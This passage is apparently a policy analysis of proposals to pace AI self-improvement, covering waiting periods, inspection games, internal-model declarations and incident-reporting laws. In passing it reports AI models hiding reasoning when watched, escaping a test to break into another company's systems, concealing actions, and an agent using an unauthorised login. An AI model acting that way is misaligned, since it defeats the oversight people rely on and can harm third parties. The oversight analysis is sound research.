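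For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would require developers to show that they can monitor their models, because this has become harder as capabilities have grown. For example, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading that reasoning. Pachocki's version of the condition is a "concrete milestone", such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. The proposal currently gives less detail on when developers may continue than on when they should stop.

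### Moving resources away from the riskiest research

*Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, responds to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked governments to help develop the tools to pace automated AI research. Fist and Khan are more cautious than Amodei. They think there is good evidence of progress towards full automation, but they are less sure how much full automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be.

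*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes first specifying thresholds at which research automated by AI systems is likely to pose severe risks. The government would act only if a company crossed one, by giving it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The company could keep using its staff and chips, which makes this the easiest of the proposals for a developer to accept.

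A company could also comply with such a rule without reducing its risky research. If it cut that research from 40% of its computing power to 20% while doubling its total computing power, it would halve the share but do as much risky research as before. The rule would need to limit the amount as well as the share.

### What another party would have to confirm

Another party needs different facts to check each rule.

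| Fact | Waiting period | Capability limit | Shift of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of completion | Yes, to start the clock | Yes, to show that the safeguards came first | Only to date the crossing of a threshold |
| Identity of the model | Yes, for every version used in research | Yes, to show that the developer tested its best model | Yes, to know which models have automated research |
| Purpose of each use | Yes, until the wait ends | No, if the limit covers all use | Yes, to sort risky research from the rest |
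| Share of compute | No | No | Yes, before and after the shift |

Dates, model versions and amounts of computing leave records that someone can compare, and technical checks on data centres may confirm some of them. Purpose is harder to verify because the same work can serve both safety and capability. For example, a researcher might use the new model during a waiting period to write a program that catches models cheating on their training tasks. This is safety work and therefore exempt, but a model that cannot cheat has to learn the tasks properly, so the program may also make the next model more capable. A log would show who ran the job, which version they used and what code it produced, but not whether they ran it for safety or mainly to improve the next model.

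Dropping the exemption would make the rule much simpler to check, but it would also prevent safety researchers from using the new model during the period set aside for studying it. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests having an independent evaluator inside the company judge borderline projects instead. Tech Trenches criticizes him for not saying whether anyone checks compliance with the 14-day wait or logs which jobs used the new model.

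Drafters could also borrow the condition on outputs from the narrower research exemption, and keep code and data the model produces out of its successor's training until the wait ended. Inspectors would then trace files instead of guessing at motives. This would prevent the new model's work from going directly into its successor during the wait, but it wouldn't stop a researcher from remembering a good idea or a company from saving up results for the fifteenth day.

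### Objections and replies

Many of the objections concern competition, because a developer that slows down alone falls behind the others. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei calling even six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei replies in the second essay that good practices spread, because recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic and those companies then copy the practice. thezvi accepts that this happens but worries that candidates may praise whatever helps them fit in. Recruitment is also a poor way to spread waiting periods, since a rival could announce one and ignore it without recruits noticing.

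Anthropic's rule binds only Anthropic. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's safety framework allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A federal law would bind other American companies but not Chinese ones. Amodei says American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to 12 months. If each new model doubled the speed of research, four 90-day waits would set a company back 180 days, about the low end of that lead. If each model made research a quarter faster, the waits would set it back 72 days. Waiting periods therefore delay research most when self-improvement is fastest, which is also when Amodei thinks they are most necessary.

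Research also continues during the wait, with older models, small experiments and human effort, so it is fair to object when someone presents the 14 days as a slowdown. Amodei claims only that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once. Hyperdimensional, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, supports laws that keep people in control but warns that fear of self-improvement could lead to policies that treat the long-standing practice of using AI to improve AI as a sickness. A two-week wait hardly does that. The 60 to 90 day wait is more open to this criticism, because a developer would have to wait even if people were supervising every step.

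Some critics distrust the regulator more than the companies. In comments reported by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure and says that the established companies would write the rules and shut others out. Amodei would limit the law to developers at or near the frontier, so most small firms would never have to wait, but a newcomer that caught up would face the same wait with far less money. A fixed number of days gives officials little to misjudge, but error or favouritism could affect decisions to extend it. A law could reduce that danger by requiring published reasons and a maximum length.

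Others think the proposals are too weak. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi finds no explanation for this belief and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. The question is useful because Amodei's first reason would not apply to such a pause. A pause on training would also remove the need to establish why someone was training a model, but companies could continue to run their existing models internally unless the pause also restricted use.

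### Which developers have accepted such rules

By December 2026 Anthropic appears to have been the only developer with a waiting period, which lasts 14 days and which it describes as an experiment. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed Amodei's September essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express, but endorsing the idea of pacing did not commit them to a waiting period of any length. None of the White House Accord's four layers of control sets a waiting period or a capability limit.

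OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Altman said that month that the company now writes a safety case (a reasoned argument that an activity is acceptably safe) before training runs that it expects to raise capabilities meaningfully, as The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports. This practice is closer to a rule on internal work than the older frameworks, which he said focused on deploying finished models. OpenAI had still not set itself a numerical limit, and The Vanguard USA found no other developer that agreed to Pachocki's proposal when he made it.

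## How one party's uncovered deployment changes the incentives of the others

A developer that waits 90 days before using a new model to build its successor gives up time that its rivals could use. It will probably keep waiting only while it believes they are waiting too. An uncovered deployment can therefore damage an agreement by helping one party gain a lead. Suspicion of such a deployment can also damage the agreement, because the other parties may stop complying even if the deployment does not exist.

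### When hiding a deployment pays

Suppose a party gains G from an undeclared deployment if the others miss it, and loses L if they find it, which they do with probability p. Compared with complying, hiding is worth on average

(1 − p)G − pL.

A party that weighs only these amounts will comply when the average is zero or less, that is, when

p ≥ G/(G + L).

With a gain of G = 10 and a penalty of L = 40, a discovery probability of p = 0.2 is enough. If the gain doubles to 20, the necessary probability rises to 0.33. If the gain stays at 10 but the penalty falls to 10, it rises to 0.5. The values here and in all the worked examples below are illustrative, and only the ratio of G to L matters.

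The formula assumes that a party loses its gain when the others catch it. But research results are hard to take back, because engineers cannot forget what they learned and the hidden model may already have improved its successor. If the party keeps its full gain and also suffers the penalty, it complies only when p ≥ G/L, which is 0.25 in the first example. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, the party would benefit from hiding the deployment even if discovery were certain.

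For an exempt deployment L is zero, so no amount of detection deters it.

Detection also takes time. If the others have a 5% chance of finding a deployment in any one month, they have a 19% chance of finding it within four months and a 46% chance within a year. A party might reasonably conclude that a short burst of hidden use is fairly safe from detection, so it matters how much the party could achieve in a few months.

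### How large a lead hidden use could give

If hidden use makes a party's research s times as fast as it would be under the agreement, and nobody notices for T months, the party gets ahead by

lead = (s − 1)T

months of ordinary progress. Research at 1.5 times the ordinary speed for four months gives a lead of two months. The table varies both values.

| Research speed (s) | Lead after 2 months | Lead after 4 months | Lead after 12 months |
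|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.2 months | 0.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 1.5 | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 2 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 4 months | 8 months | 24 months |

The value of a two-month lead depends on the rival. Based on Amodei's estimates, as reported by Freedom Bunker, it could change which American company is first but would usually still leave Chinese developers behind.

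The formula also treats s as constant. If the hidden model helps build a better one, which the party also hides, s rises over time. If s starts at 1.5 and grows by 10% a month, the lead after four months is about three months instead of two, and it widens faster each month.

### Inspection games

The compliance condition takes p as given, but an overseer with a limited budget has to decide when and where to look. Game theorists study this choice in inspection games, in which an inspector checks whether another player is meeting a legal obligation it may want to break. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) aim to find an optimal inspection scheme, ideally one that induces legal behaviour. They assume that a violator acts strategically, so a developer planning a violation would time it for the month when it least expects a visit.

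*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control problems of the 1960s and surveys later uses, such as auditing and environmental surveillance. A simple version of the game shows why inspectors should be unpredictable. Suppose an inspection always finds a violation that is under way, and G = 10 and L = 40 as before. If the overseer inspects every month, the party complies and the overseer wastes most of its money. If the overseer never inspects, the party hides its model. Neither plan is stable, so both sides end up choosing partly at random.

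Suppose an inspection lowers the overseer's payoff by 1 and a missed violation lowers it by 20. In equilibrium, the overseer inspects 20% of the time, which leaves the party indifferent between hiding a model and complying. The party hides a model 5% of the time, so the overseer's expected loss from not inspecting is 1, the same as its loss from inspecting.

The overseer can do better by announcing an inspection strategy and committing to it, which *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995), an earlier version of the chapter, calls leadership. In the example, committing to inspect 21% of the time makes hiding a losing choice, so a party that weighs only G and L stops hiding. Violations fall from 5% to none, with almost the same number of inspections.

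A commitment to inspect is hard to keep once everyone complies, because inspections then find nothing and somebody will propose saving the money. The parties could guard against this by fixing the number of inspections in the agreement, paying for them in advance and drawing the dates by lot.

It should also avoid a schedule that can run out. In a talk abstract published by the research institute MS2Discovery, von Stengel describes a multi-period game in which the inspector can induce legal behaviour "as long as inspections remain". Suppose an agreement allows three inspections a year and the overseer has used them all by the end of August. A party could then run a hidden model for four months with no risk of inspection, long enough to gain the two-month lead at s = 1.5. A separate draw each month, with no annual limit, would remove that safe period.

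The assumption that every inspection succeeds is optimistic. If an inspection finds only half of what a party is hiding, the overseer has to inspect twice as often to reach the same p. Visits to declared sites may also find nothing if the hidden model runs elsewhere, so raising p depends partly on searching for undeclared sites.

### Why inspection can reveal too much

Inspectors learn about more than compliance, so more inspection does not always help. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another might monitor it. A deal must give the monitoring state a high enough chance of catching cheating (the transparency requirement) without revealing so much that this state would rather break the deal and exploit what it knows (the security requirement).

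Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and even if monitoring were imperfect. They reason that a cheater whom the other side catches at once is no better off than with no deal, while both sides save the cost of an arms race by keeping to one. The two sides therefore disagree about inspection because of the other secrets inspectors would see.

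There may be no level of monitoring that meets both requirements. Suppose a developer complies only if the chance of detection is at least 0.2, but any access that raises the chance above 0.15 also exposes its training methods to rivals. Then no level of access satisfies everyone, even though they would all prefer a working agreement. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both sides can arm, which is closer to the position of competing AI developers.

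The requirements conflict more or less severely depending on which secrets are kept at the sites inspectors need to check. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on turning that material into weapons. The first needs inspections of a few large plants, but the second could need inspections of many military bases, which hold many more secrets.

In AI, research methods are harder to protect from inspectors than model weights are. An evaluator can test a model through an interface without receiving a copy of the weights. The main danger is that a thief could use the evaluator's access to steal the weights, which would give a rival the whole model, but good computer security can reduce that danger. A valuable research method, however, may be a few lines of code or an idea that an inspector can remember. An inspector who wants to know whether staff used a new model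 to improve its successor has to read the experiments, and the experiments contain the methods. So inspection should conflict less with secrecy under a rule about which models exist, or when training ended, than under a rule about what the models are used for.

Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to be safer where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports on them. This is less reassuring for AI than for most industries, because the firm's own secrets might be what another state most wants to learn.

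Moderate rules can need less monitoring than strict ones. For example, a few hidden nuclear weapons matter less when everyone is allowed 100 than when everyone is allowed none. The same is true of the lead a party could gain by secretly using AI in research. If an agreement banned that use, a party that secretly worked at 1.5 times the ordinary speed for four months would gain two months. If the agreement let everyone work openly at 1.3 times the ordinary speed, the same hidden effort would gain only (1.5 − 1.3) × 4 = 0.8 months. A stricter rule may slow research more, but it also makes cheating more valuable and so needs better inspection.

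### What the evidence suggests about the gain

The calculations so far depend heavily on s, and most of the evidence about it comes from the developers. Anthropic, for example, has published an R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI at least collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any measured area.

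The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% were a share of working time, and AI cut that time to zero while everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the other work, or lower, because people have to check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the constraint at the company. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI-generated work carries risks.

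In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of its threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. This is some evidence against very large values of s, but the company's earlier reasoning on the subject was weak. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported. It criticized a staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other things, and pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. A party considering whether to cheat would care about this partial speed-up.

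The most careful estimate of what happens next is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating by itself, with no growth in staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

(return to research effort) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI capability from better algorithms) > 1.

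They put the first at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The middle quantity must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is about 9% a point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% a point. Both rates fall short of the threshold, though they expect the gain per point to be rising. One sign of this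 is OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

These estimates can be used to calculate roughly how large a lead a hidden model gives. Suppose the model scores three points higher than the best model its owner may use for research under the agreement. At 4% a point, s is about 1.1 and four months of hidden use gives a lead of about two weeks. At 9%, s is about 1.3 and the lead is a little over a month. At 15%, s is about 1.5 and the lead is about two months, so the example of s = 1.5 assumes that acceleration is close to self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a gain in engineers' productivity usually produces a smaller gain in research, so even these leads may be too large.

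Some evidence points to larger values of s. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic made half a year's normal progress in two months around the time of Mythos Preview. That would mean s = 3, but a larger training run or a lucky idea could also explain one unusually good model. METR later found that Anthropic's speed had doubled. This finding rests on more than one model, but it compares Anthropic with its own past, while the gain from cheating depends on how fast rivals are moving at the same time. Those rivals were using AI for research too.

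Shortages of human judgement, data and computing power for experiments, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the possible bottlenecks, could also keep the gain small. A hidden model that proposes ten times as many experiments is of limited use to a company that can run only twice as many. But if progress did cross the threshold, small differences between developers could become very large, and a fixed penalty would no longer deter anyone.

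By late 2026, the evidence suggested that a short period of hidden use would gain a party weeks or a few months. Other parties would be less sure of this than the party with the model. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that evidence about automated research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures, and that this may make an extreme acceleration hard to detect or rule out in advance.

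### How suspicion can unravel an agreement

Consider a party that would honestly prefer an agreement that everyone keeps. Say that complying is worth V to it if the others comply, and costs it H if somebody else is secretly ahead. Leaving the agreement and racing is worth nothing either way. If the party believes with probability q that someone is cheating, it goes on complying only while

(1 − q)V − qH ≥ 0, or q ≤ V/(V + H).

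With V = 10 and H = 30, the party leaves once it thinks the chance of cheating is above 25%. Slight distrust of each rival can be enough to pass that threshold. If the party has five rivals and thinks each is 6% likely to be cheating, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is cheating is 27%. Each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord has five rivals among the signatories.

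Suspicion can also spread. Even a party that is sure its rivals are honest may expect one of them to leave the agreement out of fear, and may prepare to leave first. Its preparations then look to the others like evidence of cheating.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that inadequate inspections contributed to the 2003 war in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow the government. American intelligence agencies assumed that the programmes continued, and the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them because Iraq was good at concealment. Their suspicion had some basis, since Iraq had hidden weapons work before and planned to resume it once sanctions ended. But Iraq could not prove that its programmes had stopped without accepting inspections that it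 thought would endanger its government. A developer that refuses inspectors to protect its research methods could end up in the same position.

Developers' employees described the pressure to keep up with one another in "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter of 28 July 2026 that Fist and Khan answered. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter's key sentence is that every company and every country faces pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory, whose companies compete with one another. They disagreed about whether and how to pace development. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, and John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government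 stepped in. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to experts, companies want neutral rules and proof that a slowdown is happening.

The letter is good evidence that H is large, meaning that developers fear falling behind, but not that they would cheat on a rule that bound everyone. Boeing's case is closer to cheating. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, pressure to catch up with Airbus led the company to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result.

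In February 2026, under similar pressure, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June it called for a way to pause that several leading developers in different countries could adopt together and verify. It would not commit to pausing alone because, in The State of AI's summary, that would change who leads and achieve little else.

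The new condition makes Anthropic's restraint depend on models it cannot see. To know whether it has a significant lead, it would have to compare its best internal model with its rivals' best internal models. A rumour that a rival had a better model could be enough to prevent a pause.

Competitive pressure has limits, though. In November Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run without any agreement to protect it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Amodei as writing that the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. A developer also bears part of the risk of its own hidden model, and OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. A party that takes this risk seriously should subtract it from G.

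### When partial coverage still helps

An agreement that misses some deployments can still reduce what a party gains by cheating. Suppose a party can hide only a fifth of its research from the overseer, and the hidden model makes that fifth 1.5 times as productive. Its research as a whole then moves 1.1 times as fast, so four months of cheating puts it about 12 days ahead, compared with two months if it could hide all its research. Hiding more would increase both the gain and the risk of being caught. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. A deployment of that size uses many chips and leaves traces that a small one would not.

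A hidden model's actions can also reveal it. In July, two OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. So a party does not fully control p, although an agreement should not rely on such accidents.

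Partial coverage may slow parties that never joined. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that American rules would slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil (use to train their own models) and worse algorithms to steal. They present their proposals as tentative. The argument is strongest when outsiders are behind and copying, and it would not apply to an outsider that already had the best model.

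There is some historical support for covering only what the parties can check. Coe and Vaynman find that the most successful arms limits between the world wars applied only to building capital ships, the largest warships, because each navy could count its rivals' ships through ordinary espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. A similar AI agreement might start with large data centres and leave out small experiments. The danger is that parties would move their effort into whatever the agreement left out.

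A known exemption often does less damage than a hidden deployment of the same size. If the agreement lets every party use unreleased models for some kinds of research, and every party speeds up by half, nobody gains a lead. The parties can also plan for the exemption or ask for something in return. A hidden deployment gives its owner the whole lead and, if the others suspect it, may cause the rest of the agreement to collapse. A false alarm could also cause a collapse, so it helps if the parties know in advance which unlisted models are legitimate.

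This advantage disappears if only one party can use the exemption. That party doesn't have to stop after four months, and a year at 1.5 times ordinary speed gives it a six-month lead, three times what the hidden deployment in the example would gain. Equal exemptions also don't address loss of control. If every developer uses its exemption, each makes 18 months of progress in a year, on models that no outsider has examined.

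The parties also need to know how large an exemption is. Suppose a state discloses that its armed forces use an exempt model but not how much computing power they give it. The others know that the deployment exists and may continue indefinitely, but they have to guess s, and a worried party will probably guess high. A declared limit on computing power would let them estimate the lead without learning what the armed forces do with the model.

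## Declaring internal models and reporting incidents

Parties can estimate a rival's lead only if they know roughly what the rival is running, and the easiest way to find out is to require the rival to tell them. In a declaration, a party lists its models, their uses and its computing sites. An overseer or the other parties can then compare the declaration with whatever else they learn.

A declaration lists facts that somebody could check, such as a date or a number of chips, while a risk report gives the party's argument that its use of its models is acceptably safe. Existing American laws require developers to summarise their risk assessments, but a developer can do this without saying how many internal models it has.

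### What a useful declaration contains

A declaration should list every internal model above the agreement's size threshold and every checkpoint in use, since some of the worst Mythos Preview incidents came from early versions. For each checkpoint, the party gives the dates it was ready and first used, because another party needs both to check a waiting period. The declaration also states what the model may do on the company's systems and which safeguards are missing from any special versions. It includes the number of agents and the amount of computing to show the scale of use. The party also states what the model is used for, which is the hardest entry to check, and lists what has changed since its last report so that readers can see gradual drift.

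The specimen below covers one quarter for Heron, an invented model from an invented company.

| Entry | Declared for 1 July to 30 September |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints in use | Heron A, saved 20 July; Heron B, saved 31 August |
| First use | A on 3 August; B on 14 September |
| Permissions | Can edit company code and start training jobs of up to 64 chips without approval; cannot change access controls |
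| Safeguards removed | One version of A complies with any request; 12 staff can use it |
| Agents | 6,000 at the peak |
| Compute | 1,500 chips on average from 3 August, or 2.1 million chip-hours |
| Purposes (share of compute) | AI research 60%, product code 25%, safety research 15% |
| Changes since last report | Both checkpoints are new; limit on unapproved training jobs raised from 16 to 64 chips on 1 September |
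| Incidents | One agent used a login it had not been given; staff found this a day later |

Another party can learn several things from this declaration. The company waited 14 days before using each checkpoint, so it appears to have followed a 14-day rule. The compute entry is consistent, because 1,500 chips running for 59 days come to about 2.1 million chip-hours. If the company's data centre records showed 3 million chip-hours of internal inference, the company would have to explain the other 0.9 million. The higher job limit is easy to overlook, but it lets the same model run experiments four times as large without anyone's approval.

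### Recommendations for reports on internal use

In their guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney and colleagues want developers to use the risk report to present evidence about both misbehaving models and malicious staff under three headings taken from criminal investigation: means, motive and opportunity. For a model's means, a developer might report how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people. Evidence about motive includes "honeypot" tests, which give a model an apparently unmonitored chance to misbehave. For opportunity, the developer could report how often its automated monitors catch known bad behaviour, how often they raise false alarms, and how much model-written code it merges without human review.

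According to the guide, arguments based on a model's lack of ability will probably be the first to stop holding, because models keep improving. The guide also asks developers to give the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and to explain why they left out any evidence. Without an explanation, a regulator cannot tell whether the developer judged a test uninformative or never thought of it.

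To decide when to report, a developer would first check whether an internal system is riskier than anything it has released. The system could be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes misalignment harder to rule out, such as reasoning in something other than human language. If such a system or a serious unforeseen incident undermines the developer's previous safety case, the developer would send an update within 14 days. Otherwise it would report quarterly, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

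The 14-day trigger is the best part of this proposal, but the test for which systems are in scope has a gap. Delaney and colleagues count expanded access as a feature of risky internal use, yet their examples of systems in scope do not include a released model with new permissions. They also say that adding a single new tool does not by itself bring a system into scope, but a tool that starts training runs could matter more than a modest gain in capability. An agreement should therefore name some permissions that always trigger a report.

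The guide also lets a developer that uses several similar models report only on the riskiest, with a note on why the safety argument also applies to the others. This saves work in a risk report, but in a declaration it would leave the other parties unable to tell a legitimately omitted model from a hidden one. An agreement could require a full list of models but a detailed safety argument only for the riskiest.

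### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with the New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, which binds only the developers that sign it. The details of the Code come mainly from Delaney and colleagues.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
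| Contents on internal use | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | The same | How the developer has used the model, including to build or oversee other models; security measures; why the risk is acceptable |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Frequency | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office accepts | When a model changes materially |
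| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; only staff who need to know | Exempt from public records law; only authorised staff | Article 78 of the EU AI Act binds officials to confidentiality |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

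The Code calls for the most useful facts, because a description of how a model helped to build other models is close to the "purposes" entry in the specimen. Neither American law requires a list of models or checkpoints. New York could require one without new legislation, because the new office may impose further reporting requirements, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

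The two states' laws are nearly identical, but they differ slightly on reporting schedules and information sharing. A Californian developer can replace the quarterly schedule with any reasonable one by writing to the state, but in New York the office has to agree. New York's office may also pass summaries of internal risk to other government bodies. California's law expressly allows officials to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports, but does not expressly cover the summaries. New York's law would therefore fit more easily into an agreement in which several governments share information.

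Both states define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Three of the four kinds require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars in damage. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would normally not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until somebody got hurt. The fourth kind occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

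The Mythos Preview incidents, some of which involved concealment, could only be of the fourth kind. Anthropic attributed them to the model trying to finish its users' tasks, so a developer in that position could argue that catastrophic risk had not materially increased, and would then have no deadline. An agreement meant to provide warnings should set a lower threshold. Delaney and colleagues do this for their risk reports, which they say should include any concerning autonomous behaviour, even if nobody was harmed.

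### What regulators have published

By December 2026, neither state was due to publish anything based on these reports. California must produce annual reports from 1 January 2027, and New York from 1 January 2028. Both states' reports will contain anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. California's law does not require its report to cover the summaries of internal risk, but New York's office can include anything it considers relevant to safety.

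If California reports no incidents, readers will not know whether nothing went wrong or nothing met the definition. The state could make the number more informative by also publishing how many developers filed summaries and how many of the incidents they reported did not qualify.

The European Commission published a blank template for developers to report serious incidents on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission could not enforce the underlying rules until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to request information and access to models, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Other parties to an agreement have therefore learned little about internal models from regulators, and most of what they know comes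 from what developers publish.

### How soon outsiders learn of an internal model

A quarterly report can easily arrive after the public announcement. Suppose a developer files every 91 days and starts using a new model on a random day. The average wait for the next filing is about 45 days, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after opening it to staff. If the internal period lasts d days, the chance that a filing falls within it is

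d/91, for any d up to 91.

The table applies this to three models and compares it with a rule that requires a report within 14 days of first use.

| Model | Internal period before announcement or release | Chance of a quarterly filing during it | Warning under a 14-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | At least 21 days | At least 23% | At least 7 days |
| Mythos Preview | 42 days | 46% | At least 28 days |
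| GPT-4 | About six months | Certain | At least five months |

A regulator that relied on quarterly filings would have been slightly more likely than not to first learn of Mythos Preview from the public announcement. The real chance of learning of it from a filing first is lower than the table suggests, because neither state law requires a summary to name a model or give the date of first use.

If a developer does not intend to release a model, no release date limits the delay in public disclosure, and the developer could keep the model out of public view indefinitely by saying nothing. Confidential reports would then be the only routine way for an overseer to learn of it. Outsiders heard about Anthropic's Model 2, which Anthropic does not intend to release, because Anthropic chose to describe it.

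### Slow discovery and slow disclosure

After an incident, a developer takes time to discover it and then more time to disclose it to outsiders. A reporting deadline shortens only the second delay. Incidents in 2026 during training, testing and internal use involved different combinations of the two delays.

The training case concerns the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, which developers read to check what a model is doing. Delaney and colleagues count at least two separate incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models against this reasoning, affecting Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such training could teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable without changing what it does. Anthropic disclosed the Mythos Preview error in April but was unsure how far it had affected the final model's reasoning. Because Anthropic disclosed the error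 before fully understanding its effects, a stricter reporting deadline would not have helped.

Hugging Face noticed the July break-in days before OpenAI traced the intrusion to OpenAI's own testing. Hugging Face therefore did not need a notice to learn of the break-in, but it did not know the cause. Even New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would not have helped during those days, because it begins only when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has occurred.

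Anthropic seems to have been slower to disclose incidents from internal use of Mythos Preview than to detect them. It found the incidents while monitoring staff use and described them in the April system card, so the public waited at most about six weeks. That is quick for most industries, but long enough to matter if research is speeding up. It is also nearly three times California's 15-day reporting limit, which would have applied only if the incidents had met the state's definition.

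Slow discovery calls for better records and for ways to hear from people outside the company. The Commission wants developers to document relevant information continuously because early signs of an incident are often scattered and soon overwritten, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal. Both American states also let members of the public report critical incidents. A company in Hugging Face's position could use this channel before any developer had admitted responsibility, although officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

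To address slow disclosure, an agreement could call for a short notice within 72 hours of suspecting an incident and a full account later. Both states already let developers amend a report as they learn more. Developers might still hesitate to report before they understand what happened, for fear of incriminating themselves. The Commission has tried to reassure them that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but according to act legal's commentary, it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

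### Objections about burden and secrecy

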